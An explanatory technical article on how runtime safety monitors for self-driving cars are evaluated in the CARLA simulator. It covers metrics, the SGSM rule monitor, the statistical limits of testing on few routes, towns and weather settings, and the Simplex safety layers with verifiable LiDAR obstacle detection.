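# Testing whether driving safety monitors work across towns, routes and weather

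## Safety monitors, simulated towns and the measures used

A runtime safety monitor checks many times a second whether a self-driving car's current situation or planned motion is dangerous. It monitors the driving model, the system that plans the path and steers the car. When the monitor raises an alarm, it triggers a fallback, such as hard braking or a switch to a simpler planner. The monitor and fallback together form the safety layer, and an intervention is any time this layer changes what the driving model would have done.

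Engineers add safety monitors because driving models depend on neural networks to find pedestrians, lanes and other cars in camera images. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), gives the reasons for not trusting these networks on their own: they learn from examples and have no written specification, nobody can test them in every condition, and they can be wrong with high confidence. A monitor is therefore most useful in conditions that its developers did not foresee. Yet many researchers test monitors in a simulator, in one town, on about ten fixed routes and in clear weather, which does not show whether the results hold elsewhere.

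For example, a team might build a braking monitor on a dry city grid and then use it, unchanged, on a wet road in the hills.

### One control cycle

On the grid, the safety layer begins each cycle by reading camera images, the car's speed, the distance to obstacles and perhaps the driving model's planned path. The monitor turns these into a danger score and compares it with a threshold that the team calibrated beforehand on labelled examples. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback replaces the driving model's command with full braking. Otherwise, the command goes through unchanged. The layer then repeats the cycle. After an alarm, it must eventually return control to the driving model, for instance once the score has stayed low for two seconds.

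Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies focus on raising the alarm and do not settle how the car should recover afterwards. A simpler controller would be the natural fallback, but it is hard to build one that does not need the same camera-based perception that has just failed. The remaining options are handing control to a human, which is hazardous when there are only seconds to react, or making an emergency stop, which may be unsafe on a motorway.

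### What a monitor compares

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they connect to the network's inputs, inner layers or outputs. For the move to the hill road, it is more useful to sort them by what they compare the present moment with.

Some monitors check what they observe against an explicit rule. For example, a braking monitor might measure the distance to the nearest obstacle with a laser and raise an alarm whenever that distance is shorter than the braking distance. Other rules check plausibility, such as that a pedestrian should not repeatedly disappear and reappear in successive video frames. A stricter design comes with a mathematical proof that the car will stay within some bound as long as stated assumptions hold, such as a minimum braking strength. An advantage of this design is that anyone can read the assumptions, though they can still be false, for instance on a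 wet slope.

Unfamiliarity monitors compare the current input with the training data. A common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Trained only on the dry grid, it rebuilds grid images well and strange images badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the danger score. However, strange and dangerous are different properties. The wet hill road looks strange from the first second, even if the driving model handles it well, and many crashes could happen on streets that look normal. Ferreira and colleagues report that most detectors of this type produce many false alarms and many misses when judged by whether the monitored network was actually wrong.

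A third approach is to train a second model on cases in which the driving model went wrong, so that it learns to recognise the run-up to a failure. The survey describes a monitor by Kuhn and colleagues that learned in this way from disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car drops out of automated mode. Such a monitor is trained on the events it needs to predict, but it learns only the failures of one driving model in the places where someone recorded them.

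### CARLA, its towns and its driving score

Most of the tests discussed below take place in CARLA, a free driving simulator. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with two small towns and 18 combinations of light and weather. A town is a fixed road map with its buildings and scenery, and many more have been added since. CARLA's *Maps and navigation* describes Town05 as a squared grid with cross junctions and several lanes per direction, Town04 as a small town in the mountains with a figure-of-eight highway, and Town07 as rural, with narrow roads and hardly any traffic lights. A test could thus move the braking monitor from Town05 to Town04. For the much larger Towns 12 and 13, CARLA's documentation recommends training in one and testing in the other to expose overfitting, since they share many features but differ in building styles, road textures and vegetation.

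A route is a set path through a town, with scripted events along it such as a merging car, a pedestrian or an emergency vehicle. A weather setting is a list of numbers, which in CARLA's source code includes values for cloud, rain, fog, standing water, road wetness and the height of the sun. The default is a high sun with no cloud, rain, fog or wetness.

CARLA's public leaderboard, which runs submitted driving models over hidden routes, condenses each route into a driving score: the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines that factor as

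penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of the weights of all infractions)

with a weight of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 100 × 1/(1 + 1) = 50. A car that drives faultlessly to the halfway point and then stands still until the leaderboard ends the run also scores 50. So the driving score is a poor measure of a safety layer when it stands alone, because it lets lost progress and injured pedestrians cancel out.

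Scores from different years are not comparable either. Until March 2025 the penalty was exponential, and CARLA's developers changed it after participants found they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing. Under the old formula, a safety layer that parked the car might have raised the driving score. The sample output for version 2.1 shows a factor of 0.8 for a single red light, where the new formula gives 0.71, so scores are worth recomputing from the list of infractions where one is available.

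A simulator also allows closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. For example, braking when the monitor detects danger may save a pedestrian. In an open-loop test, the driving is a recording, so an alarm cannot change what the car does. Open-loop tests are cheap and can use real roads, but they can only establish whether an alarm came at the right moment. They also tend to make driving systems look safer than they are. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues, who found safety violations in simulation that offline tests of the same kind of network had not revealed.

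### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Take 1,000 one-second moments from the dry grid, with invented counts:

| | Real hazard | Safe moment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 19 |
| No alarm, or alarm too late | 5 | 931 |

The miss rate is the share of real hazards without a timely alarm, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments with an alarm, here 19 of 950, or 2%. In an hour of safe driving, which contains 3,600 one-second moments, a 2% rate means 72 seconds of unnecessary alarm. Some researchers report a share of safe moments and others a rate per hour, so a "false-alarm rate" means little without its unit. Accuracy is even less informative, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 95% of moments, compared with 97.6% for this one.

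Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms. Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked hazard gets a higher danger score than a randomly picked safe moment. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every hazard scores higher than every safe moment.

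The AUROC does not show whether a monitor's threshold will still work in a new place. Suppose that on the grid, safe moments score between 0.1 and 0.3 and hazards score above 0.6, with the threshold at 0.5. On the wet hill road, the scenes look less familiar and all scores rise, so that safe moments score between 0.4 and 0.6 and hazards above 0.7. The AUROC is 1.0 in both places, but with its threshold still at 0.5, the monitor brakes during much of the safe driving on the hill road.

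### From alarms to prevented accidents

Even a low miss rate at the deployed threshold leaves open whether anyone is safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that address this directly. Each takes the outcome of driving on from a given situation, scores it for safety or for progress on the mission, and averages over the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work:

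- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with faultless perception − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = progress without the monitor − progress with it

Suppose the driving model crashes in 10 of 100 drives on the grid, the safety layer prevents 6 of those crashes, and a car with faultless perception would have had none. The safety gain is 0.06 and the residual hazard is 0.04, which add up to 0.10, the hazard without a monitor. If the car's average route coverage also falls from 95% to 80%, the availability cost is 0.15.

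Guerin and colleagues tried the measures in CARLA on an emergency braking system that relied on a neural network to detect pedestrians. They ran a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars 53 times, with different disturbances to the camera image, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. A monitor checked for low contrast and for implausible jumps in the detected objects. The monitor did well when judged frame by frame on whether it detected the network's errors. It caught about three quarters of the faulty frames, with an availability cost of only 0.065.

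The results were very different when the same runs were judged by accidents. Without the monitor, 15% of the 53 runs, or about eight, ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these, about four, but the availability cost rose to 0.80. This is compatible with a cost of 0.065 per frame, which amounts to about 14 needless alarms in a 220-frame run, because a single alarm stopped the car for good. The experiment had no step for returning control, which inflates the availability cost compared with a layer that lets the car drive on. It also assumed that the car stops instantly, which makes the braking look more effective than it could be. With so few collisions, the precise figures matter less than the difference between the two ways of judging the monitor. Many of the network's errors endangered nobody, and some of the errors that the monitor missed were dangerous.

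False alarms can also do direct harm. In a second experiment in the same paper, a drone had to pick an emergency landing site, and the monitor sometimes rejected good sites, leaving the drone worse off than with no monitor.

The three measures also provide a check on published results. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the unmonitored system, so the sum has to be the same for every monitor tested on the same system and data. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared five monitors on recorded images from real roads. When they counted only the hazardous errors, the sum instead ranged from about 0.0038 to 0.0057. Their own monitor had by far the lowest availability cost of the five, 0.03, but its safety gain was exactly zero. A monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm always has a low availability cost, so that measure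 has to be read together with safety gain.

### What changes in a new place

To generalise, the braking monitor has to keep its miss rate and false-alarm rate acceptable on the hill road with the old threshold, and the whole layer has to keep preventing accidents there without reducing availability too much. The raw safety gain can be misleading here. If the driving model crashes in 30 of 100 drives on the hill road and the layer prevents 12 of those crashes, the gain has doubled from 0.06 to 0.12, but the share of crashes prevented has dropped from 60% to 40%. Guerin and colleagues state that their measures hold only for one model in one operating domain. The result can fail in three separate ways in a new town or new weather, and testing on ten clear-weather routes in a single town does little to check for any of them.

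The monitor's inputs change with the town, route and weather. Wet tarmac reflects headlights, the horizon tilts, and trees replace shopfronts. These changes affect an unfamiliarity monitor most, as in the example of the shifted scores. Different scenery may hardly affect a rule about laser distance, though rain can disturb the laser.

The driving model's mistakes change as well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained driving models in one town and four weather settings. On the hardest task, which included traffic and pedestrians, their imitation-trained model completed 83% of its drives under the training conditions, 82% in new weather and 38% in a new town. The researchers' explanation was that the models had trained in varied weather but only one town. That explanation still applies, although the models are long obsolete and the new weather was mild (cloud, and soft rain at sunset). For the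 monitor, the type of mistake matters more than the number. A monitor trained only on examples of late braking at crossroads may miss a car running wide in a downhill bend, even when every camera image looks familiar.

Finally, the fallback may stop being safe. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared on the dry, level grid and at half that on the wet descent, it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h on the grid and about 28 metres on the descent. An alarm 20 metres before a pedestrian would therefore prevent a collision on the grid but not on the descent, even though the same monitor gives the same score and correctly judges the pedestrian to be in danger both times. A table of alarms that left out stopping distance would count both as successes. Setting a simulator's weather to wet may not lengthen the stopping distance. CARLA's list of weather parameters doesn't include tyre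 grip, so a team that wants to test braking on a slippery hill has to check separately that its simulated car takes longer to stop.

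## A monitor tested on the fixed routes of one town

Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM) is a rule-based monitor that checks a car's driving against traffic law. A research group at the University of Virginia introduced it in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (2023) and tested it in CARLA on ten routes, all in Town05. The group ran it on InterFuser, TCP and LAV, the top three driving models on CARLA's public leaderboard in June 2022. The researchers worked carefully and published their data, so the limits of the test come mostly from its design.

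### How SGSM checks a driving rule

Traffic rules refer to lanes, stop signs and other cars, but a camera supplies only pixels, so SGSM uses a scene graph, in which each node is an object and each link is a relation between two objects. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral thesis on SGSM and its successors, gives the example of TCP approaching a stop line. The graph has nodes for the car (with its speed attached), lane 2 and the stop line. One link records that the car is in lane 2, and another that the stop line controls traffic in that lane.

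The monitor then checks whether certain simple statements are true of the graph. The stop rule uses two. "Has stop" is true if a stop sign or stop line controls a lane that the car is in, and "is stopped" is true if the car's speed is close to zero. Under the rule, the car has to stop at some point between coming under the control of the stop sign and leaving it. To express rules like this about the order of events, the researchers use temporal logic, a notation with symbols for "always", "next" and "until". A program converts each formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with arrows between them. The automaton for the stop rule has four states, one of which means that the car has broken the rule. At every time step, the truth or falsity of the two statements determines which arrow the automaton follows.

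In Toledo's example, TCP is driving at 10 miles per hour at 9.5 seconds, and no stop line controls its lane yet. At 21 seconds the stop line enters the graph, "has stop" becomes true, and the automaton moves to a waiting state. The automaton is still in that state at 22 seconds because the car has not stopped. At 23 seconds the car has passed the line, "has stop" becomes false again, and the automaton moves to the violation state.

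By then it is too late to prevent anything. SGSM also had no fallback in this test, so the researchers could not measure whether it made anyone safer.

The rules also only approximate the law. For example, a car that stops well before the line and then drives across it passes the check. Toledo reports that the method can express 76% of the rules in Virginia's driving code. *Scene Flow Specifications*, a follow-up paper, points out that scene graphs are not rich enough for many rules that involve timing, such as those for two vehicles entering an intersection at the same time.

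### Nine rules on ten routes

The researchers took nine rules from Virginia's driving code. Three contain a number that the law leaves open, such as how long a car may straddle two lanes. They tried three values for each of those, which made 15 monitors. Each monitor checked the graph twice a second. Building a graph and checking all the rules took 0.36 seconds on average, so a faster rate would have been difficult.

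The table shows the number of routes, out of ten, on which each driving model broke each rule at least once. Where a cell has three numbers, each is the count for one of the three values in the rule.

| Rule | InterFuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not steer right from the rightmost lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not exceed 5 / 10 / 15 m/s within 4 m of something ahead | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
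| Do not accelerate while closing to within 4 m of a vehicle | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Do not straddle lanes for more than 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 3 / 3 | 8 / 6 / 5 |
| Leave a junction within 5 / 10 / 15 s | 10 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Stop at stop signs | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The total is 188 violations out of a possible 450, or 42%. The paper's abstract reports that the driving models violated 71% of the rules on average. That figure is higher because it counts a rule as violated if the model broke it on at least one route, which happened in 32 of the 45 combinations of driving model and monitor. Adding routes can only raise it, so it isn't a failure rate and wouldn't be comparable with the result of a longer test.

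SGSM counted only the first violation of each rule on each route. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024) extended it in *The SGSM framework* so that its automaton resets after a violation. In 30 runs, they then found almost 1,400 separate violations, some lasting up to 9.25 minutes.

All these figures count broken rules, and a broken rule is not always a hazard. No one independently labelled the moments as dangerous or safe, so the test gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. The difference between a broken rule and a hazard probably matters a lot in some rows of the table. For example, all three driving models broke the rule about the rightmost lane on every route. The group's code page, less-lab-uva's *Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM)*, defines steering right as any steering value above zero, so a small correction within the lane or following a bend to the right would count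 as steering right.

The researchers looked more closely at the 17 runs in which a car seemed to stop without a reason, and judged nine of the stops unjustifiable. In four others, the car was waiting behind a stopped vehicle beyond the rule's 7-metre limit, and in the last four, a traffic light was just changing from red. So about half of these alarms did not point to a driving error.

### The routes, the weather and the source of the graphs

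Tests in Town05 commonly use ten routes. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) describes two such sets. The routes in Town05 Short are 100 to 500 metres long, and those in Town05 Long are roughly 1,000 to 2,000 metres. *M2DA* (2024), a paper about a driving model, lists the exact lengths for Town05 Long. They range from 531 to 2,101 metres and average about 1,230 metres, so the whole set is about 12.3 km long, or about 25 minutes of driving at 30 km/h.

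Researchers were still testing on a single map in 2026. In *CRRL*, Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026) tested a system that detects when a car has crashed, stalled or left the road and then tries to free it, by reversing if necessary. They ran it only in Town07, with fixed weather, fixed light and preset starting points. They say this leaves generalisation untested.

The description of the SGSM test does not give a weather setting. When Toledo later collected driving data to retrain InterFuser, he used only CARLA's default weather because none of the rules involves weather. Rain or fog could have changed how the cars drove in the SGSM test, but it could not have impaired the monitor, because the scene graphs came from ground truth, the simulator's own record of where every object is. SGSM therefore never missed a pedestrian or misread a traffic light, whatever the cameras showed. The researchers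 acknowledge this, and chose ground truth to judge the rule-checking without errors from perception.

Toledo's later experiments suggest what happens without it. In one, he trained a vision-language model, a neural network that can answer questions about images, to build scene graphs from a single camera. He then checked three simple braking rules on 199 recorded sequences from Waymo's self-driving cars on real roads. The monitor found 27 of the 34 violations that it would have found with perfect graphs. These rules needed only speeds and rough distances. The camera-based graphs did not contain lanes or traffic lights, which most of the nine original rules require.

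The other experiment was in closed loop. Toledo built a safety layer called M4PC, which checks rules on a scene graph and corrects the driving model's steering and acceleration when they would break one. He tested it on ten routes in Town05, with five runs per route. With ground-truth graphs, M4PC raised TCP's average driving score from 76.9 to 87.2. With graphs built from camera images, the score rose only to 80.0. About 70% of the improvement disappeared when the layer relied on cameras, even though the town and routes were the same.

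### What ten routes without a failure can rule out

None of the three driving models broke the following-distance rule on any route. Ten routes are too few to show that they follow other cars safely, because a model with a fairly high failure rate can avoid breaking the rule on all ten by luck.

Suppose a driving model breaks the rule on a share p of all routes, and the test routes are independent draws from those. The chance of a clean result on one route is 1 − p, and on n routes it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

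upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten routes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. A driving model that follows too closely on one route in four could therefore still pass the test. To lower the bound to 5%, a team needs 59 routes without a failure, and to lower it to 1%, it needs 299. For large n, the bound on n routes without a failure is approximately 3/n.

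A route can be almost any length, so it also helps to calculate the bound per kilometre. If failures are spread evenly along the road, the upper bound is 3 divided by the distance driven without a failure. The table below applies both calculations to four sets of CARLA routes, assuming a perfect result on each. The details of Longest6 come from *TransFuser* (2022), and those of Bench2Drive and CARLA's validation routes come from *PlanT 2.0* (2025).

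| Route set | Routes | Total distance | Upper bound per route | Upper bound per distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 10 | 12.3 km | 26% | one failure in 4 km |
| CARLA 2.0 validation routes | 20 | 248 km | 14% | one failure in 83 km |
| Longest6 | 36 | 54 km | 8% | one failure in 18 km |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | 33 km | 1.4% | one failure in 11 km |

Bench2Drive looks by far the strongest per route, but its routes are only about 150 metres long. CARLA's 20 validation routes are much more demanding per kilometre. Even they could not rule out a failure every 83 km, which is far more often than anyone would accept from a car on the road.

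When estimating a safety monitor's miss rate, n is the number of hazards, not the number of routes. If only four of the ten routes contain a real hazard and the monitor catches all four, the upper bound on its miss rate is 53%. Routes without hazards can show that a monitor rarely raises false alarms, but they provide no evidence about misses.

The formula also assumes that the routes are independent draws from all the routes that matter. Ten routes on one map share its junction designs, lane widths and scenery, and some may use the same streets. At best, the 26% bound applies to other routes in Town05.

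### Why repeated runs add little

Driving the ten routes several times is worthwhile because CARLA's traffic varies from run to run, and a single run might be unusually lucky or unlucky. But a team mostly learns more about the same ten routes from these repeats.

How much they tell it about other routes depends on the correlation r between two runs on the same route. If r is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new route. If r is 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first run and adds nothing. When a team drives each route m times, the variance of the average over n runs is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as it would be for n independent runs. The runs are therefore worth

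effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With five runs on each of ten routes and r = 0.8, the 50 runs count as 50/4.2, or about 12, independent runs. Repeating the same routes more times can never raise this effective size above 10/0.8 = 12.5.

The value of 0.8 is an assumption, but Toledo's results suggest that correlations can be high. In one version of his M4PC test, a retrained InterFuser ran a red light seven times in 50 runs, and five of these violations happened at the same place. The model drove each route five times, so this was probably the same traffic light in every run of one route. The seven violations are therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to seven. In another experiment, five trained versions of each driving model drove the ten routes five times each, which produced 250 results per model. At r = 0.8, these also count as only about 12 independent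 results.

The problem is greater when all runs begin at the same place. Fatima and colleagues tested each version of their recovery system 20 times in each of three scenarios, and they list dependence between runs as a possible weakness. The traffic in their runs started at random positions, so the correlation may well be lower than 0.8. But even at r = 0.3, 20 runs of one scenario count as only three independent ones. That can be enough to show an effect in one roundabout, but not whether the effect would occur in others.

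### The difference between towns

New routes in the same town would solve the problem of repeats, but they would still say little about other towns. A simple model shows how much this matters. Take the effect of a safety layer on a route to be the driving score with the layer minus the score without it. This effect has three parts:

effect on a route = overall average + town difference + route difference

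The town difference is the same for all routes in a town. For example, a layer may help more in Town05 than elsewhere because the town has many stop signs. The route difference covers everything particular to one route and the random variation between runs. Let T be the standard deviation of the town differences and R the standard deviation of the route differences.

A team that averages over several towns, with the same number of routes in each, also averages these differences. The average of the town differences has a variance of T²/towns, and that of the route differences has a variance of R²/routes, where "routes" is the total number across all towns. The two are independent, so their variances add up. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is therefore

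standard error = √(T²/towns + R²/routes)

Suppose T = 6 points and R = 20 points. The value for T is a guess. The value for R is plausible because the driving scores in Toledo's M4PC experiments had standard deviations of 15 to 37 points, although those were for scores rather than differences between scores.

| Test | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 town, 10 routes | √(36/1 + 400/10) | 8.7 points |
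| 1 town, 96 routes | √(36/1 + 400/96) | 6.3 points |
| 10 towns, 10 routes | √(36/10 + 400/10) | 6.6 points |
| 8 towns, 96 routes | √(36/8 + 400/96) | 2.9 points |

Going from 10 to 96 routes in one town reduces the standard error by only about a quarter, and adding more routes can never bring it below 6. Ten routes in ten different towns are almost as informative as 96 routes in one. With 96 routes in eight towns, the standard error is a third of that for ten routes in one town. The right size for a full test suite depends on these two spreads and on the size of the effect the team wants to detect.

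With ground-truth graphs, M4PC's gain for TCP was 10.3 points on ten routes in one town. If the assumed spreads are right, the 95% range for the average gain across towns is about −7 to 27 points, so the layer could be very useful or slightly harmful elsewhere.

A team that tests in one town can't check whether the guess of T = 6 is right. Every route in the town has the same town difference, so it never shows up as variation between routes. Suppose the layer gains 10 points on average in Town05. It could gain 10 points everywhere, or it could gain 2 points in a typical town and 8 more in Town05. The data would look the same in both cases. Estimating the spread between towns requires at least two towns, and with only two the estimate is very rough.

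As a result, the error bars from a single-town test are usually too small for claims about other places. With 96 routes in one town, the team would divide the spread between its routes by the square root of 96 and report a standard error of 2.0 points. That is correct for Town05, but for a new town the standard error should be 6.3 points, which the team could not calculate from its data.

T is probably not close to zero, because the imitation-trained driving model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues did much worse in a new town. A safety layer that depends on such a model's mistakes will probably be affected too, though perhaps less strongly.

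### Tuning to the test routes

The calculations so far assume that the team chose its design before the test. But developers often test a monitor, change it and test it again on the same routes. After enough rounds, the design fits those routes better than it fits other roads.

Suppose a team tries ten alarm thresholds that are all equally good in general. On the ten test routes, each threshold's average score is off by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If these errors are independent, the highest-scoring threshold will on average look about 6 points better than it really is, and the team will pick it and report that score. Repeating the runs won't correct the error, because the same threshold will keep scoring well on the same routes.

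When the SGSM researchers allowed 10 seconds for crossing a junction instead of 5, the number of routes on which TCP violated that rule dropped from eight to none. A team that chose the limit after seeing these results could have reported either figure. The SGSM researchers avoided this by reporting results for all three limits they tested and by basing the limits on outside information. For lane changes, they used empirical studies in which drivers took 4.6 seconds on average.

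A repair can also be too specific. Toledo attributes the retrained InterFuser's repeated red-light violations to a gap in M4PC's rules, which don't explicitly cover lights that change suddenly. If a developer added a rule that worked only at the traffic light where five of the seven violations happened, the total would drop from seven to two, a 71% reduction that came from a single junction.

The driving model can also be tuned to the test routes. InterFuser's developers did not train it on Town05, but *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022) says they used the town for quick development and for ablation studies, in which they removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Results from Town05 may therefore have influenced their design choices, in which case the town was not truly held out. When the SGSM researchers later tested InterFuser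 there, they may have seen fewer or different mistakes than they would have in a town new to its developers.

Keeping separate routes for the final test takes little effort and removes most of the bias from tuning, as long as the team doesn't change the design after seeing the final result. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation of End-to-End Driving Models* (2022) compared its designs on routes in Towns 1 to 4, 6 and 7, and kept ten long routes in Town05 for the final test. This doesn't address differences between towns, because the final test still takes place in one town.

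### What fixed routes are good for

There are still good reasons to begin with a small set of fixed routes. One is that it saves time. InterFuser's developers report that an evaluation on CARLA's official leaderboard took about 150 hours, while each team could use only 200 hours a month. At that rate, a team could test one version of its monitor per month. With a small local set, it can try many versions, find programming errors early and keep the long test for a promising design.

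Fixed routes also make results repeatable. The SGSM group published the recorded camera images and scene graphs from its test, with a script that recalculates the whole table of violations. Anyone who thinks the steering rule is too strict can change it and check the same drives again. This works because SGSM only observes the drives. If it intervened, changing a rule would change the drives, and the researchers would have to run the simulator again.

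The greatest statistical advantage is that a team can compare versions in pairs. Routes differ widely in difficulty, and driving each one both with and without the safety layer cancels much of that difference. InterFuser's driving scores in Toledo's experiments had a standard deviation of about 32 points. If the scores with and without the layer have a correlation of 0.8 across routes, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) × 32, or about 20 points. With ten routes, the standard error for that town is 6.4 points. If the team instead drove ten routes with the layer and ten different ones without it, the standard error would be 14.3 points, and reducing it to 6.4 would take 50 routes for each version. To benefit from pairing, the team has to analyse the difference on each route, not just compare the two averages.

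Some claims don't require a representative sample. One clear example is enough to show that SGSM can detect a car running a stop sign, and the researchers had 22 runs with such a violation. The test also proved that leading driving models of 2022 regularly broke basic traffic rules, since a single town is enough to refute the idea that they never did. M4PC's effect on stop signs is similarly convincing evidence that its mechanism works. With ground-truth graphs, TCP's stop-sign violations fell from 55 to 6 in 50 runs, and this was exactly the behaviour that the layer's rules were meant to correct. However, no number of clean routes can establish that a layer will always prevent a given kind of failure, which requires a mathematical proof and assumptions that hold on the road.

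## A proven safety layer tested in clear weather without traffic

Since nobody can yet verify a driving model's neural networks, some engineers pair the model with a much simpler safety layer that they can analyse mathematically. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, developed such a layer and tested it in CARLA in 60 short runs, all in clear weather and without traffic. This is a tiny sample of driving conditions, but that matters less the more the mathematical proof can establish without testing.

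### A detector with a guaranteed range

Synergistic Simplex extends an older design, Perception Simplex, which deals with one kind of failure, where the driving model doesn't detect an obstacle at all. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) chose this failure because it recurs in the investigation reports on fatal crashes. In three of the four crashes they list, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path.

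The safety layer finds obstacles with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a rotating stack of lasers. In each direction, the detector starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope of the line from each reflected point to the next one up. On a flat road, the slope stays close to zero. When the beams hit the back of a parked car, each point lies almost straight above the last, so the slope jumps. The detector counts any jump of more than 10 degrees as an obstacle. It doesn't need to identify the object, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

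The beams fan out with distance, so a low object far away can fit between two of them. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, calculated from the beam angles and the height of the sensor how tall an obstacle has to be for certain detection at each distance. They then fitted a straight line above the result. The detector is guaranteed to see an obstacle of height y at distance x if

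y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detector's settings.

This bound leads to a maximum safe speed. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain for the lowest obstacle that matters, minus a safety margin. Let a be the car's braking deceleration and L the delay before it brakes. A car travelling at speed v covers vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. Setting the sum equal to D and solving for v gives

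maximum safe speed = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For their simulated car, the researchers assumed a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of a saloon car's rear. This gave a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies that D was about 21 metres, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. The gaps between the LiDAR's beams, rather than its range, limit this car's speed.

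As the car drives, the safety layer compares its own list of obstacles with the driving model's. If the driving model has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the layer brakes.

### Adding lane estimates

In the new CARLA test, Perception Simplex braked for obstacles anywhere in its field of view because it had no information about where the lanes were. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety layer the driving model's estimate of the lane boundaries. The layer then brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores any that are further away.

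Safety engineers normally forbid this kind of link, since an error in the unproven model could disable the layer meant to catch it. Bansal and colleagues derived a condition under which they consider it acceptable. They represent the driving system as a graph whose arrows show how a fault can spread from one function to another. The safety layer may use an output if no path of arrows connects that output to obstacle detection in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because a single fault there could cause errors in both the driving model and the safety layer.

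The design also includes a link that sends information about missed obstacles back to the planner so that it can steer around them. TransFuser++, the driving model in the CARLA test, cannot accept this information. The researchers tested the link separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

### Sixty runs past parked obstacles

To simulate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded TransFuser++'s controls on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in place, so the car drove on as if nothing was there. This gives every version the same fault, but the test doesn't measure how often TransFuser++ misses parked obstacles on its own.

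The researchers ran three versions ten times each with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times each with it beside the lane.

| | In lane: collisions | In lane: routes finished | Beside lane: collisions | Beside lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

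Both safety layers prevented every collision. The car never finished a route with either layer when the obstacle was in its lane, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped after emergency braking. When the obstacle was beside the lane, using lane estimates raised completion from 10% to 70%. In the other three runs, the car braked, which the researchers attribute to lane estimates that placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

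If all 20 runs are independent, Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between one and seven completed runs. The paper doesn't name the town or state whether the ten runs used ten different routes, though it mentions "all routes" in the second experiment. With no traffic and replayed controls, repeats of a single route should end almost identically, so the mixed results suggest that the routes or obstacle positions varied.

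If both layers drove the same ten routes, a paired test would be more appropriate. It gives a p-value of 0.03 if the newer layer also finished the one route that the older layer finished, and 0.07 if it didn't. If the runs were repeats of one route and their results had a correlation of 0.8, ten runs would provide little more information than one independent run. Judging by its design, the lane link probably reduces needless braking, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

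### Why a narrow test might be enough

Ten runs without a collision would normally leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. A defender of the test could reply that this bound is for systems we know only from their results, whereas the safety claim here follows from geometry. A laser beam that leaves the sensor at a given angle is at the same height 20 metres away in every town. On this view, the simulation only has to show that the software does what the proof describes.

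*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) restates the conditions under which the bound holds, then applies it to an air taxi that checks its landing site for obstacles.

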